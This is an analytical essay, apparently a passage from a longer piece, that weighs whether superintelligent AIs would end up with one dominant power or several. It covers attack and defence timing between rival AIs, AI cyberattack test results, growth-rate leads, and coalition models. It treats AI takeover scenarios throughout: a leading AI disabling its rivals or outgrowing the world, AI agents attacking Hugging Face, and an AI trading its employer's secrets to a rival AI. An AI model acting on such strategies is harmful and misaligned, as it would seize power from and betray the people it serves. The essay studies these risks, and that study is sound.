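If a leader faces ten rivals and the contests are independent, it would need about a 93% chance against each rival to have an even chance of defeating all ten. A leader that falls short of this may still eliminate most of them. With a 90% chance against each, it would have a 93% chance of leaving no more than two, so a world of eleven powers would probably end up with one, two or three.

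The chances may well not be independent, because the rivals might share weaknesses. If they all ran on the same software, or were near-copies of one model, a single flaw might expose all of them. In the extreme case, the leader would defeat either all ten or none, and its chance of total victory would be 0.9.

The lags between arrivals would also link the leader's chances against different rivals. Suppose every rival needs the same amount of time to prepare its defenses and the leader can attack them all at once without slowing down. The rival that arrives soonest after the leader then has the best chance of being ready, so if the leader can beat that rival, it can beat all the later ones too.

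Other effects would make total victory harder. The leader would have to divide its resources among ten attacks, which could slow each one. If this cut its chance against each rival to 80%, its chance of defeating all ten would be 11%, assuming the outcomes were independent. Having more projects would also shorten the gaps between them. Ten rivals that arrived at even intervals over a year would be about five weeks apart, so the nearest would have much more time to prepare than a single rival a year behind.

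Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest making AIs more varied, so that an attacker would have to plan a different attack for each. They admit that this could make it harder to give them all good values with one method. Having more AI projects would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build such AIs.

### How long attack, defence and lag might be

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that the lag and the defence time will each probably be longer than the attack time. A long lag alone would be enough for the first superintelligence to win. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the second superintelligence arrived that long after the first, and an attack took only days, the second would lose however quickly it could defend itself.

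The second AI's developers could reduce this danger by preparing its defences before it arrived. Suppose the first AI can attack 30 days after it arrives, and the second arrives on day 60 and needs 15 days to build a defence. That defence would be ready on day 75, which is 45 days too late. If the developers had the same defence ready 50 days sooner, on day 25, the second AI would survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest using AI tools that find and patch flaws automatically.

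They also suggest limiting the resources AIs can use, which would slow both attack and defence. In their example, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50, and the lag is 51. The lag and defence total 101, so the leader just wins. If scarcity makes attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the lag and defence total only 126, so the second AI survives.

By the same arithmetic, making both AIs faster favours the leader unless the lag shrinks as well. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence 50, and the lag is 20. The second AI survives because the lag and the defence together take 70 days, less than the attack. If both AIs become able to act ten times as fast, the attack takes 10 days and the defence 5. With the lag still at 20 days, the second AI needs 25 days in total, and the leader wins easily.

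When the lag is short, the result depends mostly on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this balance can change as both sides invest more. For example, a wall along a whole border may be far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, if invaders can walk around the shorter one. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in the Second World War.

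Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same idea to software. Suppose a system has ten unknown flaws. The attacker and the defender each find some of them at random, and the defender fixes those it finds. If both find x flaws, the attacker ends up on average with

x × (10 − x) / 10

flaws that it can still use. The table also shows its chance of having at least one.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws on average | Chance of at least one |
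|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When attacker and defender both put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two rarely find the same ones. As their effort keeps growing, the advantage shifts to the defender, because few flaws remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions.

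This is some reason to think that very capable AIs could defend themselves well, but the last column shows why that may not be enough. If a single flaw would let an attacker disable its rival for good, a defender that had fixed nine out of ten flaws would be in as much danger as one that had fixed only one. Real networks usually have several layers of protection, though, so an attacker may need more than one flaw.

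The leader might also put in much more effort than its rival. If it found all ten flaws and its rival found five, the leader could still use the five its rival missed.

The pattern holds only for weapons where a defender can eventually cover every line of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible against missiles, since interceptors can get in each other's way. Suppose the defender has one interceptor for each attacking missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target. On average, one missile gets through if ten attack, and ten get through if a hundred attack.

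Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated searches for flaws in a defender's systems could help either side in the short run. More searching might favour the attacker at first, but the defender benefits if automated tools tend to find the same flaws. In the long run, defenders would have a clear advantage if they could find most of the flaws faster than new ones appeared.

### What AI models can do to computer networks

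In 2026 AI models became much better at cyberattacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

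AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks for models to attack. That spring, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

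In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models did their own security research and built or repaired the tools they needed.

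The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Five months and 15.4 hours are not a fair comparison of defence and attack times, because the builders were making a test as well as a defence, and nobody was defending the network during the attack. The models also only had to obtain one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, which is far less than permanently disabling an organisation.

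AISI made the models' task easier by disabling their safeguards and some of Windows' protections. A mistake in the router's set-up also let them reach internal services more easily than AISI intended. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and bigger budgets or human help might have improved them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

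There is much less evidence about AI defence. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) points out that defenders can use the same models to look for flaws. The British intelligence agency GCHQ is building an AI-powered national cyber defence, but ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* says this may take five years. A more informative experiment would have one AI attack a network while an equally capable AI monitored and repaired it.

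Even that experiment would be weak evidence about superintelligences. They might replace most of their software with code they had proved secure, or keep backups that an attacker couldn't find. They might also find kinds of attack that no human has thought of. The 2026 results make fast attacks on today's networks more plausible, but they don't show whether defence would take longer than attack in a conflict between two superintelligences.

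### What the model leaves out

In the model, no attack can succeed against an AI once it has put up a defence. In practice, the leader could keep looking for new weapons. If each new weapon had a 5% chance of breaking through, a rival would have less than a 50% chance of surviving fourteen of them.

Defeat is permanent too, so an AI can't return from a hidden backup. And the outcome depends only on timing, although relative strength would probably matter as well. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a formula from the economics of conflict that would give the leader a chance of winning of

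C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ),

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power each side spends on the conflict and m measures how much an advantage matters. A leader that spent twice as much as its rival would win 67% of the time if m were 1, and 97% if m were 5. The shape of the takeoff would then matter again, as Bostrom thought, because it would affect how far ahead the leader was when it attacked.

The model also has only one round. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider this reasonable if the AIs' first encounter is likely to decide everything. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) instead models the race between the United States and China as a series of interactions. With more rounds, the second AI might catch up, or the leader might attack in a later round to prevent this.

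The model also assumes that the AIs can't make deals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the second AI has no reason to make concessions, since the leader could accept them and still attack. Binding agreements would solve this commitment problem. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also allow that a leader with much to gain from trade might keep its word, which would favour a multipolar world. But AIs that could make binding agreements might also merge, or the weaker ones might form an alliance, and the model includes neither possibility. Its probability that several AIs survive the first attack is therefore not the probability that the world stays divided.

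Humans don't appear in the model either. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict between AIs and humanity would be more like a conventional war and need a different model. But a rival AI's computers would be in some country, whose government might treat an attack on them as an attack on itself. If that country had nuclear weapons, the leading AI would have to be able to disarm it too, or be willing to risk retaliation.

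## A leader that outgrows its rivals

An AI that attacked its rivals would risk failure and perhaps nuclear retaliation. It could avoid both by instead growing faster than everyone else until nobody could resist it, possibly without breaking any law or treaty. Whether a small lead could become large enough for this depends mostly on how growth changes once AIs do the research and run the factories.

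### The arithmetic of a four-month lead

Suppose two AI projects follow exactly the same path, but one is four months behind. A project's "capacity" here means whatever decides a contest between them, such as research output or industrial production.

A leader four months ahead of a follower always has twice the follower's capacity if capacity doubles every four months, and 2⁴ = 16 times as much if it doubles every month. Faster growth makes the same lead more valuable, but the ratio stays fixed as long as the doubling time does.

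The ratio rises if growth keeps speeding up. Suppose capacity is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the number of months from now and T is 12 for the leader and 16 for the follower. The leader's capacity doubles by month 6, again by month 9 and again by month 10.5, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The leader's advantage is

(16 − t) / (12 − t),

which is 1.3 at the start, 5 in month 11 and 41 in month 11.9. The follower is still only four months behind.

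Which pattern applies depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose both projects devote all their research capacity to increasing that capacity, so each doubling makes them work twice as fast. If every doubling needs the same amount of research, each takes half as long as the last. If each needs twice as much research as the last, the doubling time stays constant. If each needs about 2.8 times as much, each doubling takes longer than the last, and capacity grows only with the square of time. The table shows the leader's advantage in each case.

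| Research needed for each doubling | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 11 | Month 11.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1.3 | 1.7 | 5 | 41 |
| Doubles each time | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rises 2.8-fold each time | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The second row assumes a four-month doubling time. The third assumes that by month 0 the leader has been growing for 16 months and the follower for 12.

So diminishing returns to research could keep a small lead small, or even shrink it. Many economists doubt that AI would dramatically speed up growth, as Clancy and Besiroglu note in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on the question.

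Accelerating growth also can't last. The formula gives the leader infinite capacity in month 12, so something must slow its growth before then. Suppose both projects stop growing at the level the leader reaches in month 11.9. The follower reaches that level in month 15.9, and the two are equal again. From month 11 to month 15.5, the leader has at least five times the follower's capacity. To stay dominant, it would have to use that period to gain something the follower couldn't later match.

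### Leads in time and leads in ideas

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. People who expect this kind of gradual, or "soft", takeoff usually think many projects would advance together. Kokotajlo still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

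He argues from military history that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and at 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

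The German example overstates the advantage of a 1939 army, since the world of 1910 couldn't have supplied much of the fuel and equipment it needed. But even a weaker version of the claim would leave open why no country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution.

Kokotajlo answers that ideas leaked. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. He expected an AI company to find secrecy easier, because it would have far fewer people to watch and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. In his model, each project can publish its discoveries or hoard them. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the biggest hoard has the most ideas to work with. It can pull ahead of every other project even if the others together discover more.

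A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed a mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is a year ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival needs only about five weeks to gain 100 ideas, so the leader needs 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

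Kokotajlo compares two projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, that is like a strong wind pushing both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

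A leader therefore has to produce much of the world's progress itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of all strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage, though he gave no calculation. He also pointed out that a company wouldn't have to fight a government it could control through lobbying.

### Outgrowing the world economy

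The researcher Tom Davidson asks a similar question about countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative. Once AIs and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output. Davidson thinks this could make growth accelerate. His graphs use the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

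where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k sets the pace. The curve has the same shape as 1/(T − t), with T equal to 1/(kY₀). A larger economy has a smaller T, so being bigger works like having a head start. A country whose economy was a third larger than its rival's would be in the position of the leader with T = 12 facing a follower with T = 16.

Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off, the other countries, which produce the remaining 75%, could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

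Davidson thinks AI might raise the United States' share of world output from 25% to about 70%. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share of 25% can't rise eightfold, but American output could grow eightfold relative to everyone else's. The ratio would then go from 25:75 to 200:75, giving the United States 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

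No country makes everything it needs, though. Chips, for example, depend on machines and materials from all over the world. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. But a leader whose economy doubled every year, or eventually every week, could recover quickly, and it could reduce the damage by cutting its trade ties gradually. He therefore finds this objection unconvincing.

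He takes the spread of technology more seriously. AIs would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American AIs might, for instance, show German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell this advice, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

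To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that made its own companies rich. Davidson doubts that it would normally make the effort. He thinks a ban is more likely if a small group seizes power in the United States, or if the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Like Bostrom's conspirators, the members of such a bloc might fear that some of them would later exclude the rest, but he thinks a shared ideology might keep them together.

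A country could use space to make a temporary lead permanent, because almost all of the Sun's energy misses Earth. If a country had 90% of world output when it ran out of new technology to discover, others would eventually catch up. But if it had already taken 90% of the solar system's resources, the others would have little left to grow with. It is less clear whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

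Davidson deliberately leaves out war. A country that expected to become irrelevant would have the same reason to attack early as the declining power in Fearon's model, so a leader might provoke a war simply by growing.

### Organisations made of copies

A leader might also grow faster because it was better organised. Large companies have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more customers. But the cost of coordinating employees rises faster than their number, so companies eventually stop growing. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that AGIs would remove most of this cost. If a company's workers were all copies of one AI with the same goals, nobody would have to check whether they were lying or pursuing their own careers. Loyalty to the same person would be enough, so the copies wouldn't need utility functions, as they might for a merger.

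Such a company could also gain by absorbing other monopolies. Suppose one company has a monopoly on batteries and another on the cars that use them. For simplicity, assume production costs nothing and the car company sells 12 − P cars at a price of P.

| | Price of a battery | Price of a car | Cars sold | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate monopolies | 6 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| One owner | No charge between divisions | 6 | 6 | 36 |

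Each separate company adds its own markup, which drives away buyers, so a single owner makes more money and charges less. Dai sees no efficiency reason why one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. He expects some countries to try this and outcompete those that refuse.

In the discussion below the post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that laws already stop companies from becoming too powerful. He also doubted that countries compete on efficiency in peacetime, since inefficient ones don't disappear. Dai replied that inefficient countries would still control a shrinking share of resources and have less influence on the future. But he acknowledged that many people in the West had once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets, which should make us cautious about predictions like his.

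If all countries reorganise at the same time, economies of scale favour one of them only if it is already larger or has AIs its rivals can't match.

In 2010, Shulman made a related argument about emulations. An organisation could save a copy of a worker at its most alert moment, run that copy for each short task and then delete it. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity several times, but it would be a one-off gain. The organisation could gain more by training thousands of copies in different ways, keeping the best as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. Workers who cared about their own survival would resist being deleted, but members of a superorganism would consent.

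If such experiments raised the growth rate, the leader could pull away even if growth rates then stayed constant. If two economies start out equal and one doubles every three weeks while the other doubles every four, the first is about 20 times as large after a year. Shulman concludes that one nation could quickly gain most of the economic and military power if others lacked or banned superorganisms.

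Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* replies that shared values are hard to maintain and don't guarantee good coordination. Workers who are all fresh copies of one mind never become specialists, and copies that do specialise may develop different values. Hanson thinks that property, contracts and trade would achieve most of what Shulman wants from shared values. He expects somewhat larger organisations, but none that covers the whole civilisation.

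Dai thinks copies of an AGI could specialise and stay loyal, which would weaken Hanson's objection. The Hugging Face attack gives Hanson a little support, because most of the agents were copies of one model and they still overwrote each other's work. But the agents improvised their organisation within days, and a company could plan one much better.

### Factories, leaks and stolen models

Better ideas can't speed up growth much if factories take a long time to build. Davidson illustrates this with a company that has a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It would control almost all of the world's useful thinking, but other people would still own about $400 trillion of physical capital. If it had $1 trillion of equipment that could copy itself every month, it would have

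$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

after nine months. If the equipment took a year to copy itself, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. Competitors would probably have equally good AI long before then. In a later note, Davidson called the faster version more plausible, because he now expects the company to have much more capable AI by the time it starts building.

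When hardware is the bottleneck, the leader's advantage stays roughly fixed, but it may be large. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho and published by the research organisation Epoch AI, examines whether companies with a tenth of the leader's computing power can keep up. It reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

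Rivals can copy the leader's methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a company that learned a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

Rivals can also train their own models on the leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it worked. Ho guesses that distillation makes up for some, but not all, of a tenfold gap in computing power. A leader could prevent distillation by keeping its best models to itself, but it would lose the revenue from selling access to them.

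Theft would be more damaging, because a rival that stole the leader's model weights would immediately have equally good AI. But if the leader had ten times as many chips, it could still run ten times as many copies. Theft is therefore a much bigger threat to a leader whose advantage is in software than to one whose advantage is in hardware.

A comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks will become much rarer once AIs replace the people who know the secrets, since no human spy could work inside a company staffed by AIs. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. The argument about leaks assumes that the AIs are loyal. An AI with its own goals might trade its employer's secrets to a rival AI for some control over the future.

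### How close the race is now

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of more than 50 tests of AI models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from its release in March 2023. The next 17 models to take the lead, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks.

These figures make the race look closer than it was, because they count models instead of companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor o1 for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. But some changes in the lead came from differences too small to be statistically meaningful.

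Epoch AI has also measured how far other groups of models trail. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, while companies keep the weights of closed models private.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones in cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

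The three figures come, respectively, from Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, its analysis of open models and its *Open-weight models*. The true gaps may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months could be nearly eight.

The gaps also vary over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China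 wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). This is consistent with Amodei's estimate, since a model can do well on general tests and still be worse at hacking.

By Kokotajlo's reckoning, a four-month lead would equal about three years of the Industrial Revolution if progress were 10 times faster, and 33 years if it were 100 times faster. Today's gap between open and closed models would therefore reach his 30-year threshold only near the top of his range. The average gap between Chinese and American models would reach it if progress were about 51 times faster.

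But even if the race is close now, one side could become dominant later. In the example of accelerating growth, the leader starts with only 1.3 times the follower's capacity and later reaches 41 times. The lag is four months at both points, so someone who measured only the lag would see no change. The warning sign would be that each doubling took less time than the last.

The index shows no clear sign of this. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. However, an extra point doesn't represent a fixed amount of research or production, so the models' output could be accelerating even while the index rises steadily.

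Followers also keep up because leaders sell access to their models and publish some of their research. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" as progress accelerated. If they did, distillation would become much harder, and tests of released models would no longer show how far ahead the leaders were. Ho adds that companies with more computing power can run more AI researchers, which could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

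## Coalitions against the strongest

An AI that outgrows each of its rivals still can't rule if they combine against it. Millidge raised this objection in his San Diego keynote and developed it in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* in January 2026. He concludes that if no AI gains a decisive strategic advantage early, the likely result is a fairly stable oligopoly, in which a few AIs keep one another in check.

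### Snowballs in strategy games

Millidge takes the case for a single ruler seriously. In games such as Civilization, land supports cities, and cities produce the soldiers and science that win more land. Against computer-controlled opponents, the player's empire eventually becomes so strong that finishing the game is boring. Designers try to slow this growth by making large empires unhappy or expensive to run, but Millidge thinks large empires in history tended to do better than small ones in these respects. They suffered instead from officials and nobles who pursued their own interests. AIs might largely avoid that problem, so he expects their growth to snowball for longer.

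Games between human players usually go differently. Everyone expands until they run into their neighbours, and a few players may lose everything in the early wars. Then the others ally against whoever is strongest or most aggressive and weaken that player. After many rounds of diplomacy, the survivors tend to form two alliances of almost equal strength, occasionally three, which fight until the end. Human players form these alliances because they foresee the snowball, and Millidge expects AIs to foresee it too. A leading AI could then beat any one rival but not several at once. If growth also brought diminishing returns, the leader would stop pulling away, and the balance could last indefinitely.

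He calls his essay highly speculative and says it would be "foolhardy" to make such predictions with any confidence. He adds that extremely fast growth could leave no time for a coalition to form. He also thinks games exaggerate how readily people form coalitions, because players can talk instantly and mostly care about winning, while historical rulers communicated slowly and wanted other things besides relative power.

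He also sees a second chance for one AI to dominate, when AIs begin to settle space. Distant settlements would probably be easy to defend, so an AI that stopped its rivals from launching self-replicating probes could take nearly everything beyond Earth while those rivals survived at home. But it would have to keep blocking their launches for thousands or even millions of years.

Millidge's evidence is mostly his experience of these games, whose designers usually give players similar starting positions. The games show that strategic players can stop a leader's advantage from snowballing, but we need a more exact model to say when they would.

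### Three powers that leave one another alone

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a group, such as a junta, whose members have no institutions to protect them from each other. Each member has a fixed amount of power. Any members who together have more power than the rest can remove the rest for good, and the survivors can then do the same again. Nobody can make a binding promise. Each member wants above all to survive, and then to have as large a share of the remaining power as possible.

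Suppose three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. The weaker AI in any pair therefore won't help the stronger one remove the third. All three survive, although nobody protects them and they may have no goodwill towards each other.

If we add an AI with a power of 10, it could beat any one of the other three. But those three have a combined power of 12 and know that they can live together afterwards, so they remove the strongest AI and all three survive.

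If instead the 5 grows to 8, it has more power than the 3 and the 4 combined and rules alone. So the three can safely unite against the 10 only if dividing its resources leaves none of them stronger than the other two combined. If the 5 takes more than 6 of the 10 units, it will have over 11 of the 22 total units and can remove the other two.

A coalition is stable if no group inside it is both strong enough to remove the others and stable itself. If all the AIs have almost but not exactly equal power, the stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, where each number is twice the previous one plus one. Four AIs are unstable because three of them can remove the fourth and remain stable. Seven are stable because removing the others would take a group of at least four, and groups of four, five or six are themselves unstable.

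In Yudkowsky's scenario of twenty superintelligences, the fifteen weakest would remove the five strongest and then stop. An unstable balance therefore doesn't have to collapse into a single power.

The two great alliances at the end of Millidge's games can be compatible with the model, even though two unequal parties can't coexist in it, because an alliance isn't a single party. Suppose AIs with powers of 8, 3 and 2 are fighting an alliance of 5, 4 and 3. The first side is stronger, by 13 to 12. But if it won, the AI with a power of 8 could remove both its partners, so those partners would have good reason to keep the war undecided.

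### When every useful power survives

An older theory gives weak states better prospects. *The Balance of Power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A system is stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. Resources are stable if the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others. AIs could all survive for a long time even while their shares of wealth and power changed greatly.

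In this theory, a state is "essential" if some alliance would win with it and lose without it. In the basic version, every essential state survives and the others don't. A threatened state can save itself by giving resources to one of the states threatening it.

For example, if powers with 3 and 4 units threaten a power with 5, it can give 2 units to the power with 4. The three then have 3, 6 and 3 units. The power with 6 has exactly half of the total, so the other two together can't beat it. But neither of them will help it gain more, because with more than half it could beat them both. The power that gave up 2 units is safe as soon as it hands them over, so nobody has to trust a promise.

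The table compares this theory with the model of Acemoglu and his colleagues.

| Powers | Acemoglu and colleagues' model | Essential-state theory |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All survive | All survive |
| 3, 4, 8 | The 8 rules alone | The 8 rules alone |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | The 10 falls | All survive |
| 0.5, 3, 4, 5 | The 0.5 falls | The 0.5 falls |
| 1.5, 3, 4, 5 | The 5 falls | The 1.5 falls |
| Twenty nearly equal powers | The five strongest fall | All survive |

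They disagree about the 10 because only the second theory lets it avoid defeat by offering something in return. The other three can defeat it only if they all join, since losing even the 3, their weakest member, would leave them with 9. The 10 therefore needs to win over only one of them.

In the fifth row, the 1.5 is too weak to decide a contest among all four, so it isn't essential. But in the first model it is useful to the 3, because together they can hold off the 4. The 1.5, the 3 and the 4 can therefore remove the 5 and live together afterwards. An AI or a group of humans with little power might survive in this way by helping to protect someone stronger, though a power of 0.5 would be too small here.

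Which theory fits AIs better depends partly on what they can transfer to each other. Niou and Ordeshook, in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, assume that power comes from a single resource that states can divide as finely as they like. Chips roughly fit this assumption, but algorithms don't, because an AI that shares a better algorithm with a rival strengthens the rival without becoming weaker itself.

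The theory also depends on what the parties want. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) assumes that leaders limit their pursuit of resources to ensure that their countries survive. It concludes that narrow self-interest can then protect countries' sovereignty even without a government above them. But an AI that only wants staples might not care whether it survives, as long as a successor makes enough of them.

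Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986) also shows that systems of two to five states can be stable when one state's gain is always another's loss, and that conflict helps keep them stable. This fits the example of 3, 4 and 5, where each AI is safe because the other two can't trust each other.

### Why the coalition might not form

Niou and colleagues quote the political scientist Quincy Wright, who wrote in 1942 that an aggressor in a balance of power expects to meet "an invincible combination of the others". But the others may have reasons not to combine.

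One obstacle to a coalition is that AIs lose something by resisting the leader, but benefit from the others' success even if they stay out. Suppose three AIs would each gain 10 from stopping the leader and lose 4 by taking part, and two participants are enough. If two take part, each ends up with 6, while the one that stays out gets 10. If the AIs can't coordinate, each might take part with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between joining and staying out. Two probabilities do this. At about 72%, the coalition fails 19% of the time, and at about 28%, it fails 81% of the time.

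The 3, the 4 and the 5 wouldn't be tempted to let each other do the work against the 10, because they would lose if any of them stayed out. That temptation is greatest when a coalition has strength to spare.

But an ally that the coalition can't do without is also a good one for the leader to win over. Without binding promises, nobody should join the 10, since it would remove its partner next. If the 10 could bind itself to share the spoils, joining it might be the safer choice. The next table assumes that the winners divide everything in proportion to their power and the losers get nothing.

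| AI | Share if the three remove the 10 | Share if it joins the 10 | Confidence in the three needed to refuse the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 33% | 80% |
| 4 | 33% | 29% | 86% |
| 3 | 25% | 23% | 92% |

The 3 is the easiest to win over. The 10 would also prefer it as a partner, because the 10 would keep 77% of everything after winning with the 3 but only 67% after winning with the 5. In a 1999 model with three states, Powell found no general tendency for states to side against the stronger one.

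The rivals might also notice the danger too late. Suppose the 5 grows by 10% a month while the 3 and the 4 grow by 5%. It will have more power than both combined after a little over seven months. If the rates are 100% and 50%, this takes about five weeks. An alliance that takes two months to negotiate would therefore be in time at the slower rates but not at the faster ones.

AIs might form alliances much faster than states do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves within hours, but their goals barely conflicted. AIs that didn't trust one another would have to check each other's code or weapons before allying, and the strongest AI could use that time to grow stronger.

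They also have to be able to see how strong the leader is. If an AI that looks like a 5 has secretly become an 8, the 3 and the 4 together can no longer stop it. *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, a book about how states respond to potential threats, treats the value of waiting as an important part of the decision to balance against a rising power. Waiting may reveal what the rising power intends, but it also gives it more time to grow. If the others act too early, they may start a war with an AI that was never going to dominate them.

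Even with plenty of warning, the 3 is in danger whether or not it helps the 4 remove the growing 5. If it helps, the 4 will remove it next. If it does nothing, the 5 will become an 8 and remove them both. Its best hope is to help weaken the 5 without destroying it, so the 5 can still protect it from the 4. In Millidge's games, coalitions often hold back a leader this way. Weakening an AI by a chosen amount might be harder, because an enemy could destroy half its chips but couldn't erase half its discoveries.

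### What binding promises do to a balance

In Fearon's account of war, two sides may fight because they can't make binding promises. With three parties, being able to make binding promises can also lead to an attack. Parties with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 leave one another alone because any two that removed the third couldn't trust each other afterwards. If the 4 and the 5 could bind themselves by merging, they would have 9 against 3 and could remove the 3 without fearing each other. The 4's share of everything would rise from 33% to 44%, and the 5's from 42% to 56%.

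The 3 wouldn't necessarily be the victim, though. The table shows what each pair would get if the two AIs merged, removed the third and divided everything in proportion to their power.

| Pair that merges | Weaker AI's share | Stronger AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 43% | 57% |
| 3 and 5 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 and 5 | 44% | 56% |

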